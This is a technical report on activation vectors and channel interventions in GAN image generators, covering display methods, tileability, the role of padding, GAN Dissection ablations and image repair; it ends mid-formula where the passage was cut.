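# Activation vectors for seeing and controlling structure in GAN images

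## How a GAN builds an image, and what an activation vector is

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that learns from a collection of images to produce new images of the same kind. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the design. One network, the generator G, takes a list of random numbers, the latent code z, and turns it into an image. The other, the discriminator D, takes an image and returns an estimate of the probability that it came from the training collection. Training improves D's estimates and at the same time adjusts G so that D makes more mistakes. A single objective covers both, which D maximises and G minimises:

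E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image and E is an average over many samples. The discriminator is not needed after training. The generator is then a fixed function from latent codes to images, and activation vectors consist of numbers it computes between the code and the image.

### From latent code to pixels

A convolutional generator keeps its intermediate results on a grid laid out like the image, so the top left corner of the grid becomes the top left corner of the image. Progressive GAN is a convenient example because *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) lists the size of every layer in the version trained on 30,000 celebrity photographs.

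The input is a latent code of 512 numbers. The first layer turns it into a 4 by 4 grid with 512 numbers at each position. The next layer is a 3 by 3 convolution. To compute one new number at a position, it takes the 3 by 3 block of positions centred there, multiplies each of the block's 9 × 512 numbers by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and divides the sum by five if it is negative. It repeats this with 512 different sets of weights, about 2.4 million weights in total, to produce 512 new numbers at each position. The layer uses the same weights at every position, so a given vector of 512 numbers has much the same effect anywhere on the grid, apart from the influence of its neighbours and the image border. This makes it reasonable to take a vector from one position and use it at another.

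The generator then upsamples the 4 by 4 grid to 8 by 8 by copying each position into a 2 by 2 block, and two more convolutions add variation to the copied blocks. After eight such doublings, the grid measures 1024 by 1024. The number of values per position stays at 512 up to the 32 by 32 grid, then halves with each doubling, reaching 16 at full resolution. A last layer combines those 16 values into three, for red, green and blue. The whole computation uses 23.1 million weights and runs once per image.

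### Channels and activation vectors

The output of a hidden layer is a feature map, an array of C × H × W numbers with C channels, each covering H rows and W columns of positions. There are two natural ways to divide it.

Each of the C channels (some papers call them units) is an H × W grid of numbers, one for each position. An activation vector is the list of C numbers at a single position, one from each channel. *Visualize and Paint GAN Activations* (Herdt and Maass, 2024) uses this term for a single pixel of a hidden layer. A feature map of 512 × 16 × 16 contains 131,072 numbers, which can be divided into 512 channels of 256 numbers each or 256 activation vectors of 512 numbers each.

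Suppose channel 37 takes high values wherever the image shows foliage. The channel by itself is then only a rough map of the foliage across the image. An activation vector holds the values of all 512 channels at one place. In the middle of a tree, its 37th entry is high, and the other 511 may reflect the colour of the leaves, the light, the blur or how near the trunk is. In the sky, the 37th entry is low and the other entries form a different pattern.

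Some generators rescale each activation vector as a whole. Progressive GAN divides every activation vector by the root mean square of its entries after each 3 by 3 convolution, so vectors at different positions can differ in direction but not in length.

A vector's position on the grid gives its place in the image. On a 16 by 16 map that feeds a 512 by 512 image, each position covers a cell of 512 / 16 = 32 pixels on a side. Counting from zero, the vector in row 5 and column 9 covers pixel rows 160 to 191 and pixel columns 288 to 319. The cell size depends on the layer. In a 1024 by 1024 Progressive GAN image, one position covers 256 by 256 pixels on the 4 by 4 map and 8 by 8 pixels on the 128 by 128 map, so the choice of layer limits how small a structure an edit can single out.

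A vector's influence is centred on its cell but extends beyond it. Each 3 by 3 convolution spreads a change one position outward on every side. Progressive GAN has two convolutions after each doubling of resolution, so a change to one vector on the 16 by 16 map can reach at most a square 6 positions wide at the next resolution, then 16, 36 and 76, and finally 156 pixels wide in the 512-pixel image. That square covers about 9 per cent of the image, compared with 0.4 per cent for the cell. The effect tends to be weak near the square's edge, because few paths through the network lead there. Still, neighbouring vectors affect heavily overlapping areas, and an edit with a sharp edge on the grid will not have a sharp edge in the image.

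### Three generator designs

Most work on GAN activations uses one of three generators. They differ in whether the later layers receive anything besides the feature map, which matters for editing.

In Progressive GAN nothing does. The latent code enters at the first layer only. If someone replaced the entire 16 by 16 feature map of one image with that of a second image, the output would be exactly the second image. (The name refers to the training method, which begins with 4 by 4 images and adds layers for higher resolutions step by step.)

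BigGAN, which Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) presented in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, takes a category label, such as a breed of dog, along with the latent code. It splits the code into one chunk per resolution, joins each chunk to a vector representing the category, and uses the result to set a gain and an offset for every channel at that resolution. A later variant, BigGAN-deep, feeds in the whole code each time. The code and the category therefore still affect the layers after the one where someone edits the activations. BigGAN also uses a self-attention block from an earlier design, which passes information directly between distant positions, so the 156-pixel limit does not apply to an edit made before that block.

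*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) describes StyleGAN2, a generator whose first feature map is a learned constant, the same for every image. A separate mapping network turns the latent code z into a second vector, w. This network has eight layers, according to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025). At each convolution layer, a learned linear step turns w into a list of scaling factors, called style channels, one for each incoming channel. Before convolving, the layer multiplies channel i by its factor mᵢ at every position. This rescales the i-th entry of every activation vector on the map by the same amount, so w can strengthen a quantity across the picture but cannot by itself limit the change to one place. The generator also adds random noise maps, which vary small details.

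In StyleGAN2, the layers that process an edited activation vector therefore still use style channels set by the original image's w. Herdt and Maass name this as a limitation of their method, because the structure that a vector produces also depends on those later inputs. Replacing the whole 16 by 16 feature map with one from a second image would reproduce the second image in Progressive GAN, but in StyleGAN2 it gives something close to what Karras and colleagues call style mixing, with the coarse content of the second image and the finer rendering of the original.

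StyleGAN2 also changed how channels are normalised, which makes local edits cleaner than in the original StyleGAN. StyleGAN normalised each channel by its actual mean and variance over the whole map, so a strong value at one position changed the scale everywhere else. Karras and colleagues believe the generator exploited this by producing a localised spike that set the signal strength for the rest of the map and left a droplet-shaped blob in most images. StyleGAN2 instead divides by a quantity it computes from the weights and the style channels alone. The blobs disappeared, and a change at one position no longer rescales the others.

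### Four ways to intervene

With h for an activation vector, the interventions that researchers have tried on generators come down to four.

| Intervention | What changes | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a whole vector | h becomes another vector v | all channels, at chosen positions |
| Add a scaled vector | h becomes h + αs, where α sets the strength | all channels, at chosen positions or everywhere |
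| Force some channels | chosen entries of h become zero (ablation) or a high fixed value (insertion) | a few channels, at chosen positions or everywhere |
| Change the latent code | z or w moves in a chosen direction | the whole image |

Replacing the vector at a position erases what was there, while addition shifts the existing vector. The result of addition therefore depends on the starting vector, and if α is too small, the old structure may remain visible. Replacing h with v is the same as adding v − h, which is a different vector at each position. Replacement also makes it easy to fill an area with copies of a single vector, which looks natural for some structures, such as fur, but not for others.

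The term "steering vector" now usually refers to the second row of the table. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, give the standard recipe, which researchers apply to language models and to diffusion models. Collect the activations of a layer in cases where a concept is present and in cases where it is absent, average each group, and subtract:

s = E[h | concept present] − E[h | concept absent]

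What the two groups have in common cancels out, and the difference, s, is added back to the network's activations, h, as h + αs. Work on GANs has used all four interventions, often without calling them "steering". In a broader sense, a steering vector is any vector added to hidden activations, or substituted for them, to change the output in a chosen way.

GAN researchers were already subtracting averages of latent codes in 2015. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) built DCGAN, a generator that turned 100 random numbers into a 64-by-64-pixel image. Earlier research on word vectors had found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", and Radford and his colleagues tried the same arithmetic with faces. They averaged the latent codes of three generated men with glasses, subtracted the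 average for three men without glasses, and added the average for three women without glasses. The generator turned the resulting code into a woman with glasses, and small random changes to that code gave eight more such faces. Doing the same arithmetic on the pixels produced only a noisy overlap of misaligned faces.

Averaging was necessary because the results were unstable with a single example per concept. Each code probably also determines the pose, hair and background, and averaging three examples is probably enough to dilute these. Radford and colleagues also averaged the codes for faces that looked left and for faces that looked right, and found that moving random codes along the line between the two averages turned the head. This "turn" vector differs from a steering vector, as this report uses the term, only in its place in the network. They presented pictures as evidence but did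 not count how often the arithmetic failed. Because the latent code governs the whole image, the method also can't control where in the picture the glasses go.

The same paper contains an early channel ablation. The researchers marked 52 windows by hand in 150 generated bedrooms and fitted a classifier to tell activations inside the marked boxes from activations elsewhere. They then removed the 200 channels to which the classifier gave a positive weight. Most new bedrooms had no windows, and some had a door or a mirror instead. The rooms kept their general composition, but the image quality dropped.

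### Where GANs stand in 2026

GANs are no longer the leading way to generate images. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reports that diffusion and flow models follow written prompts better than GANs do. Diffusion models start from noise and remove it over many steps, while flow models learn a more direct path from noise to image. According to the survey, industry still uses GANs where speed or fine control through the latent code matters more.

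The gap is small on a narrower measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which researchers commonly use to compare generators. FID measures how far a set of generated images lies from real ones, and lower is better. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026) reports scores for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at 256 by 256 pixels. BigGAN scores 6.95, and StyleGAN-XL, a larger successor of StyleGAN2, scores 2.30. The paper's own GAN scores 1.56 in a single step, ahead of the best one-step flow model in the comparison at 1.72. The best diffusion model there scores 1.13, but it uses several hundred network evaluations per image. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026), published in the same month, reports 1.29 for a one-step generator that is not a GAN. These scores are weak evidence of how well a generator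 follows prompts or gets a layout right, because the images come from fixed categories and FID relies on a classifier that tends to respond to texture more than to shape.

The newer GANs also differ internally from the three designs above, in different ways. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) kept convolutions but removed the mapping network and the style channels, and still improved on StyleGAN2's FID for faces, from 3.78 to 2.75. The later layers of such a generator have no style inputs to interfere with an edit to its activations. The GAN of Hyun and colleagues is a transformer. It still has a grid with a vector at each position, but attention lets every position influence every other, which removes the geometric limit on how far an edit can reach.

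They also found that later stages of a transformer GAN, trained in the usual way at several resolutions, rewrote much of what they received. The image at an intermediate stage often differed from the final one by more than 80 per cent of the final image's magnitude. This casts doubt on the common view that early layers fix the layout and later ones fill in the detail. Adding a training term that ties the intermediate images to the final one reduced the mismatch.

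## Extracting an activation vector and displaying what it stands for

Nobody can tell from the numbers in an activation vector alone whether they stand for an eye or a patch of fur. Herdt and Maass turn the vector into a picture by filling a whole feature map with copies of it and running the rest of the generator:

1. Generate an image from a random input and keep the feature map of one hidden layer.
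2. Choose a position on the map and copy the activation vector v found there.
3. Write v into every position of the map.
4. Run the remaining layers on the altered map.
5. Look at the image that comes out.

On a 16 by 16 map, step 3 copies v to all 256 positions. This overwrites what the other 255 positions held, so the picture depends on v and any later inputs, such as StyleGAN2's style channels and noise.

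### Why the vector comes from the generator itself

Herdt and Maass advise against skipping the first two steps and making up v from random numbers, because such a vector would probably lie outside the range that the layer produces. The entries of a real activation vector depend on one another. For example, if channel 37 is high for foliage and channel 80 is high for green surfaces, the two will often be high together, and training has fitted the later layers to such combinations. Independent random draws for 512 channels would almost never reproduce these combinations.

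Herdt and Maass report no trial with random vectors, but an earlier experiment gives indirect support. In *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) took activations from ResNet50, a network that classifies photographs, and inserted them into a hidden layer of StyleGAN2. Copying the activations directly failed, but applying a learned linear conversion to each activation vector made the reconstructions recognisable. For activations from the third of ResNet50's four stages, the conversion raised the similarity between original and reconstructed images from 0.31 to 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match. The unconverted activations described the photographs well, but in a different format from the one StyleGAN2 uses.

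The same experiment shows how much time the forward pass saves. A classifier computes the activation vector from the image, so displaying a vector means searching for an image that would produce it. The usual search starts from noise and adjusts the pixels by gradient descent. Herdt and colleagues used 512 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through the classifier. For 500 images this took between 238 and 589 seconds, depending on the stage, while going through StyleGAN2 took about 6 seconds. A generator computes the image from the activation vector, so no search is needed. Displaying one of the generator's own vectors takes even less computation, since it needs neither the classifier nor the conversion.

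*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* nevertheless uses the slower method to turn millions of activations from a classifier into a browsable map of what the network has learned.

### Four generators and the structures in them

Herdt and Maass applied the procedure to three publicly available StyleGAN2 models and to a generator of their own.

| Training images | Image size in pixels | Structures they name |
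|---|---|---|
| AFHQ Wild: faces of wild animals | 512 × 512 | eyes, whiskers, different kinds of fur |
| LSUN Church: photographs of churches | 256 × 256 | none |
| BreCaHAD: breast cancer tissue under the microscope | 512 × 512 | different kinds of cell nuclei |
| In-house scans of stained tissue | 1536 × 1536 | whole tissue types |

AFHQ Wild is a small dataset, with 4,738 of the roughly 15,000 images in the full AFHQ set, according to *Training GANs with Stronger Augmentations via Contrastive Discriminator* (2021).

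The in-house generator takes a 1536 by 1536 field of random noise, shrinks it to a 3 by 3 map and then enlarges it to full size. At the 3 by 3 stage it also receives a summary of a tissue image, which Herdt and Maass compute with a separate network trained to detect tumours. During training, they ran each generated image through that same network and penalised any difference between its summary and the original one. This stabilised training, but the generator now needs a summary for every image, so they draw one at random from a stock of 24,522. No style channels act on the later layers, although skip connections carry features of the noise past the 3 by 3 stage.

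The size of the named structures depends partly on the resolution of the activation map. On a 16 by 16 map, one vector covers 32 by 32 pixels of an AFHQ image, about the size of an eye. In the tissue generator, Herdt and Maass place structures at a layer with a 6 by 6 map, where one vector covers 256 by 256 pixels, enough for a whole region of tissue.

Herdt and Maass chose the names by looking at the displays. They did not count how many vectors gave a recognisable structure or ask other people to name the displays independently. Their examples show that such vectors exist in these generators, but not how common they are.

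### Tileable and non-tileable vectors

Filling the whole map works well for some vectors and badly for others. A vector taken from fur covers the image with natural-looking fur, but in one published example, a vector taken from an eye produced a single long, stretched eye at the top of the image and fur everywhere else. Herdt and Maass call a vector tileable if its structure repeats naturally when the vector fills an area, and non-tileable if the structure stretches instead.

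For non-tileable vectors, they write v into a grid of small square blocks spaced across the map and leave the original activations in between. The grid size is the side length of a block in positions. At size 2, each block holds four copies of v and covers 64 by 64 pixels of a 512-pixel image. With this grid, the vector that had produced one stretched eye produced a regular array of eyes.

Herdt and Maass compared grid sizes 1 to 5 and the full fill on non-tileable vectors from the three StyleGAN2 models. The structure may not appear if the blocks are too small, and it stretches if they are too large. Sizes 2 and 3 looked best. They recommend displaying every vector twice, once with the full fill and once with a grid of size 2 or 3, because nobody knows in advance whether a vector is tileable. The grid is harder to read for a tileable vector, which appears as patches of fur or tissue scattered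 over another picture. It also shows v less purely, since the activations between the blocks influence the result. Repeating the grid display on several images would help separate v's contribution from that of its surroundings.

A second experiment compared grid sizes quantitatively. Herdt and Maass generated 512 images with each StyleGAN2 model, passed them through a classifier and took the classifier's activation vector at one random position per image as a target. They then used gradient descent to search for two generator vectors, one for the blocks and one for the space between them, whose image would reproduce the target on average. Over three runs per model, the match was best overall at size 2 and always worst when a single vector filled the whole map.

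The single vector was almost certain to do poorly, because the search had only half as many numbers to adjust. The comparison between grid sizes is fairer, since every size used two vectors. Its result agrees with the choice of size 2, which was made by eye, but is not a direct test of that choice. The experiment found its vectors by gradient descent, whereas the display procedure samples them from generated images, and nobody judged how readable the pictures were.

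### Measuring tileability

If a vector is tileable, its two displays should look alike wherever the grid display contains v. Herdt and Maass built a test on this idea. They generated 2,048 images and took one vector at a random position from each, always from the StyleGAN2 layer named b16.conv1, which has a 16 by 16 map. For each vector they made a full-fill display and a display with grid size 2. They passed both through ResNet50 up to its second stage, averaged the classifier's activation vectors over the area of the blocks, and compared the two averages:

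f̄ = Σₚ mₚfₚ / Σₚ mₚ

similarity = (f̄_grid · f̄_full) / (‖f̄_grid‖ ‖f̄_full‖)

Here fₚ is the classifier's activation vector at position p, and mₚ is 1 inside the blocks and 0 between them. The second formula is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the two averages are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. The mask m excludes the parts of the original image that remain between the blocks in the grid display, which would otherwise lower every vector's score.

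As an example with invented numbers, suppose the classifier had only three channels, for fur, round dark shapes and edges. A fur vector might give an average of (4, 1, 1) in the grid display and (5, 1, 1) in the full fill. The dot product is 20 + 1 + 1 = 22 and the lengths are √18 and √27, so the similarity is 22 / 22.05 ≈ 0.998. An eye vector might give (2, 4, 1) in the grid display, where the blocks contain eyes, and again (5, 1, 1) in the full fill, which is mostly fur. The dot product is 10 + 4 + 1 = 15 and the lengths are √21 and √27, so the similarity is 15 / 23.81 ≈ 0.63.

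Herdt and Maass sorted the 2,048 vectors by this score and published the four highest and the four lowest. The top four look tileable and the bottom four do not. Herdt and Maass set no threshold and did not describe the middle of the ranking, so the test does not estimate what share of the vectors is tileable.

Setting a threshold would require labeling a sample of displays by hand and finding the cut-off that agrees with the labels, probably for each generator separately. The second stage of ResNet50 outputs no negative numbers, so the cosine cannot fall below 0, and features common to most images will push it well above 0 even for a poor match. The averaging also discards the arrangement of features within the blocks, so a distorted structure could score well if it kept the right textures.

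The random choice of position affects the ranking too. With 2,048 draws over 256 positions, each position comes up about eight times. If an animal's two eyes together cover four positions, only about 32 of the vectors come from eyes, and most of the rest come from fur or background.

### Why an eye needs contrast around it

Herdt and Maass observe that non-tileable vectors need contrast in the surrounding activations, but they do not investigate why. Research on position information in generators suggests an explanation, though applying it to their vectors is an inference they did not test.

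After a full fill, every position on the map holds the same numbers, so away from the borders a convolution produces the same result everywhere:

y = (W₁ + W₂ + … + W₉)v + b

Each Wₖ is the table of weights for one of the nine positions in the 3 by 3 block, numbered row by row from the top, and b is a constant. The next two layers also receive identical vectors. To draw an eye, with its dark centre, rim and two corners, the layers must produce different values at different places, but identical inputs give them no basis for doing so. Fur looks much the same everywhere, so it needs only small random variation, which StyleGAN2's noise maps can supply.

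The borders are an exception. A 3 by 3 block centred on the top row reaches one row beyond the map. Most generators fill the missing positions with zeros, a practice known as zero padding, and three of the nine terms then drop out:

y_top = (W₄ + W₅ + … + W₉)v + b

The top row therefore gets a different vector from the interior, and this vector is the same along the whole row except at the corners. The difference spreads inward like any other local change, and from the edge of a 16 by 16 map it can reach at most 62 pixels into a 512-pixel image, though StyleGAN2's upsampling filters may extend this slightly. This could let the generator treat the top of the image differently from the middle, but not distinguish one place along the top from the next. That would fit the example with the long eye at the top and fur elsewhere.

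Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Positional Encoding as Spatial Inductive Bias in GANs*, ran a very similar test at the other end of the generator. They replaced StyleGAN2's learned 4 by 4 starting map with a single value, repeated at every position and in every channel. The images still had structured borders, which looked alike across images. In a StyleGAN2 without padding, the same operation covered the whole image with one colour or pattern, so the structure came from padding. The test used arbitrary values instead of a sampled activation vector, so it shows the general effect of a uniform map but does not distinguish a vector for fur from one for eyes.

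Xu and colleagues also explain this mathematically. If the input is random noise with the same distribution everywhere and there is no padding, each channel has the same average at every position, and the correlation between two positions depends only on the offset between them. This description roughly fits fur but not an eye. In SinGAN, a generator that learns from a single picture, removing the padding left plausible patches of balloon texture but destroyed the arrangement of ground, sky and balloons.

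Ordinary images depend on padding as well. When Xu and colleagues trained Progressive GAN on celebrity faces without padding, the faces lost much of their structure. The sliced Wasserstein distance, another score for which lower is better, rose from 4.15 to 8.53. Supplying explicit coordinates at the first layer lowered it to 5.69. StyleGAN2 was less affected, and its FID on faces rose from 5.68 to 6.13.

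An intervention on trained generators supports the same conclusion. In *High-fidelity GAN Inversion with Padding Space*, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2022) kept StyleGAN's weights fixed and replaced the zeros around its feature maps with values that a second network computed for each image. They could then combine the contour of one face, taken from the padding values, with the facial details of another, taken from the latent code. But they also replaced StyleGAN's learned starting map, so padding may not account for the whole effect.

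*Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2021) lists two ways besides padding that position enters StyleGAN2: the noise maps, and faint traces of the pixel grid left by upsampling and other operations. Karras and colleagues found that fur in StyleGAN2 images tends to stay at the same pixel coordinates when the animal's head moves. The fine detail of fur therefore depends little on the exact position of the coarser structures around it, which may be another reason it survives a full fill.

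Diffusion models depend on borders in a similar way. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, trained small models on handwritten digits with circular padding, which removes the border by joining opposite edges of the image. The outputs looked more like texture and less like digits. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Position Encoding in Diffusion U-Net for Training-free High-resolution Image Generation*, measured how well a linear layer could predict coordinates from the activations of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. The error was 0.006 with zero padding, 0.033 with circular padding and 0.077 for random features. It rose to 0.039 in the central part of an image twice as wide and high, where the borders are further away. Some of the increase under circular padding may come from running the model with padding it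 wasn't trained with.

In the grid display, the edges of the blocks can play the same role as the image borders in a full fill. Each block of eye vectors meets different activations on all four sides, and the later layers can use that difference to build a centre and a rim. The preferred block sizes fit this explanation. The surroundings can influence a block up to 62 pixels in from each side, just under two positions of 32 pixels, so they can reach every part of a block of size 2 or 3 but not the centre of a block of size 4 or 5. The influence fades well before that limit, though, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

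## Finding the channels that produce a named object

Herdt and Maass start from an activation vector and display it to learn what it represents. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) started from a name, such as "table", and searched the feature map for the channels that produce tables, rather than for activation vectors. They used Progressive GAN generators trained on photographs of rooms and churches. Each channel is a small map of the image, so they could compare it with an object's outline to see how well the two matched. After finding channels that matched a class of object, they switched channels off and on to learn which ones cause the object to appear.

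### Matching channels to classes

The outlines come from a segmentation network, or segmenter, a separate model that labels each pixel with the kind of thing it shows. The segmenter covered 336 classes of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. Bau and colleagues added classes for the top, bottom, left and right half of every object, to find channels that specialise in parts.

For a channel u and a class c, they enlarge the channel's map rᵤ to the size of the image and mark every pixel where it exceeds a threshold t. They then compare the marked area with s_c(x), the area that the segmenter assigns to the class in image x. The measure is intersection over union, or IoU:

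IoU(u, c) = E|(rᵤ > t) ∧ s_c(x)| / E|(rᵤ > t) ∨ s_c(x)|

The numerator is the average number of pixels that lie in both areas, and the denominator is the average number that lie in at least one. An IoU of 1 means that the areas always coincide, and 0 means that they never overlap. A label gets a lower IoU if it is too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to dogs and cats. Only the label "pet" has a perfect IoU, while precision or recall alone can mislead.

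Each pair of channel and class has its own threshold. Bau and colleagues choose it on a separate set of images by maximising I/H, the mutual information of the two areas divided by their joint entropy. This ratio is 0 if the areas are statistically independent and 1 if each fully determines the other.

In this invented image of 4 by 4 pixels, the numbers are the values of the enlarged channel, and the segmenter has labelled the four bold pixels "table".

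| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | **6** | **8** | 5 |
| Row 4 | 0 | **7** | **3** | 1 |

Different thresholds give different scores:

| Threshold | Pixels above it | Also labelled "table" | In either area | IoU | I/H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
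| 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

I/H is highest at a threshold of 2, where the IoU is 0.80. Suppose a second image contains no table, but the channel exceeds 2 at three of its pixels. Across both images, the table area and the area above the threshold still share 4 pixels but now cover 8 together, so the IoU falls to 0.50. A channel therefore scores well only if it is active on tables and inactive elsewhere.

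In a generator of dining rooms, channel 65 of the third layer matched tables with an IoU of 0.34 over 1,000 images, although the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. In that layer, 31 of the 512 channels matched tables or parts of tables. In a generator of living rooms, channel 37 of the fourth layer matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29, and 65 of the 512 channels in that layer matched sofas. Most channels that match objects lie in the middle layers.

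These are moderate scores. Two areas of equal size share about half their pixels at an IoU of 0.34, and only a tenth at 0.05. Bau and colleagues required a minimum IoU of 0.05 for a label, and also required the areas to agree on more than 75 per cent of pixels. Some of the mismatch may come from the segmenter. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) report in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* that the segmenter's own mean IoU on objects is 0.234.

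The 2020 paper also simplifies the threshold by marking the top 1 per cent of each channel's values for every class. This avoids a search for the best threshold but limits the score for large objects. If sofas cover 10 per cent of all pixels, a channel that marks 1 per cent can't score above 0.10, even if every marked pixel lies on a sofa.

A good match does not show that the channel produces the object. In a generator of kitchen images, Bau and colleagues used the peak value of one window channel to predict whether an image would contain a large window. They were right 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the generator often produced large windows when this channel was inactive, so other channels can probably produce them too.

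### Testing for cause

To test for cause, Bau and colleagues choose a set of channels U and force their values at chosen positions. Ablation sets them to zero. Insertion sets them to a constant k that depends on the class. If U causes trees, the trees should disappear after ablation and appear after insertion. The average causal effect measures the difference between the two:

δ(U → c) = E[s_c(image after insertion)] − E[s_c(image after ablation)]

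The average is over random images and positions. If trees cover 45 per cent of the tested pixels after insertion and 4 per cent after ablation, the difference is 0.41. Bau and colleagues divide this difference by the share that the class covers in unedited images, so that rare classes can be compared with common ones. If trees normally cover 10 per cent, the effect is 4.1.

The constant k is the channel's mean activation where the class is present, weighted by how much of each position the class covers. If a channel has the value 4 at a position that a door fills completely and 2 at a position that a door half fills, then k = (1 × 4 + 0.5 × 2) / 1.5 ≈ 3.3. The values of k for all 512 channels form an average activation vector for doors. Setting every channel at a position to its k replaces the whole activation vector there, as Herdt and Maass do, except that they copy their vector from a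 single place in a single image. Bau and colleagues wanted to know how few of the 512 entries are enough to produce the object.

Testing every set is impossible, since there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 channels from 512. They instead give each channel u a weight αᵤ between 0 and 1 and apply the interventions in part:

partial ablation: r becomes (1 − α)r

partial insertion: r becomes αk + (1 − α)r

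A weight of 0 leaves a channel alone, and a weight of 1 replaces it completely. Gradient descent then adjusts all 512 weights together to minimise

−δ(α → c) + λ‖α‖₂

The first term rewards a large causal effect. The second, scaled by λ, penalises large weights and so favours a small set of channels. Each channel's starting weight is its IoU for the class from the matching step, divided by the highest IoU of any channel. During the search, half of the sampled positions contain the class, and the other half do not but would if every channel were set to k. Without this selection, a search for door channels would mostly sample sky and grass, where no setting produces a door. After the search, Bau and colleagues keep the 20 largest weights and set the rest to zero.

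The 2020 paper suggests that much of this procedure is optional. Bau and colleagues simply ranked the channels of a church generator by their IoU with trees and ablated the top 20. This removed 53.3 per cent of tree pixels over 10,000 images and left the buildings in place.

### Which objects disappear

In a generator of conference room images, ablating 20 channels for each object class removed most people, curtains and windows from 1,000 random images. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely vanished. But windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms. In some scenes, a similar-looking object, such as a painting, replaced the window.

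Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove if the generator has learned that the scene always contains it. Chairs are part of what makes a room a conference room, and building codes require windows in bedrooms. They did not test this explanation. A simpler one is that an object that appears in nearly every training image may occupy more channels, so ablating a fixed 20 leaves many of them working. The living-room generator has 65 sofa channels, so an object can occupy far more than 20. Radford and colleagues had removed most windows from bedrooms by dropping 200 channels, though in a different generator and with some loss of quality. Ablating 20, 50 and 100 channels per class would help separate the two explanations.

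Insertion is less dependable than ablation, since the same 20 door channels produce a door on a building but not in the sky.

### Repairing faulty images

Ablating channels can also remove defects from generated images. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images that most strongly activated each of the 512 channels and, in about ten minutes, picked out 20 channels whose images showed obvious defects. They then compared the effect of ablating those 20 channels with that of ablating 20 random ones.

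| | FID | Raters who found it more realistic than the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 43.16 | – |
| 20 faulty channels ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random channels ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The FID scores come from 10,000 images selected for high activation of the faulty channels, so they measure how well the repair works on images likely to need it. The gain on the generator's ordinary output would be smaller. An extended abstract by the same group, *On the Units of GANs* (2019), gives different figures for what appears to be the same experiment, with FID falling from 52.87 to 32.11. The relative improvement is similar, at 39 per cent compared with 37 per cent in the full paper.

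Bau and colleagues also tried to find the faulty channels automatically. For each channel they selected the 10,000 images out of 200,000 that activated it most and computed their FID. Of the 20 channels with the worst scores, 10 were also on the list they had made by hand.

Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, tested this automatic selection on three Progressive GAN generators, using 1,000 images per generator that people had marked as faulty. They compared it with their own method, which treats "fault" as one more class to match. They trained a classifier on 2,000 hand-labelled images, used it to outline the faulty regions, and ranked the channels by their IoU with those regions. The table gives the FID for each set of images.

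| | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty images, unedited | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random channels ablated | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Channels with the worst FID ablated | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Channels that best match the faults ablated | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Matching channels weakened over several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal images | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

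The automatic selection made faces worse. FID compares a set of images with the whole range of real ones, so a channel that responds to one unusual but flawless kind of image also scores badly. In the church generator, one of the five worst channels by FID produced natural-looking images.

Matching the faulty regions worked better, but it has limits too. Tousi and colleagues' most thorough repair weakened 20 per cent of the channels in each of several layers, and people judged about half of the repaired images to be normal. Some faces lost their glasses along with the defect. Ablating more channels in a single layer removed more of a stain but also damaged the trees and the church around it. On StyleGAN2, Tousi and colleagues had to choose the channels for each image separately, and FID fell only from 117.91 to 113.08 in a test of 100 images.

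### Style channels with local effects

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, changed individual style channels in StyleGAN2 instead of editing the feature maps directly. A style channel is a factor by which the generator scales one channel of a feature map. A StyleGAN2 for 1024 by 1024 images has 9,088 style channels, of which 6,048 act on feature maps and 3,040 act on the layers that convert feature maps to colour. Changing the colour channels had no localised effect, so they concentrated their search on the other 6,048.

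For each style channel, Wu and colleagues compute a gradient map, which shows how strongly each part of the image would respond to a small change in that factor. They work on a 32 by 32 grid to save computation. A segmenter divides the same grid into regions such as hair, mouth and clothes. For each region M, they threshold the gradient map so that it marks as many cells as the region contains, and compute

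overlap = |marked cells ∩ M| / |M|²

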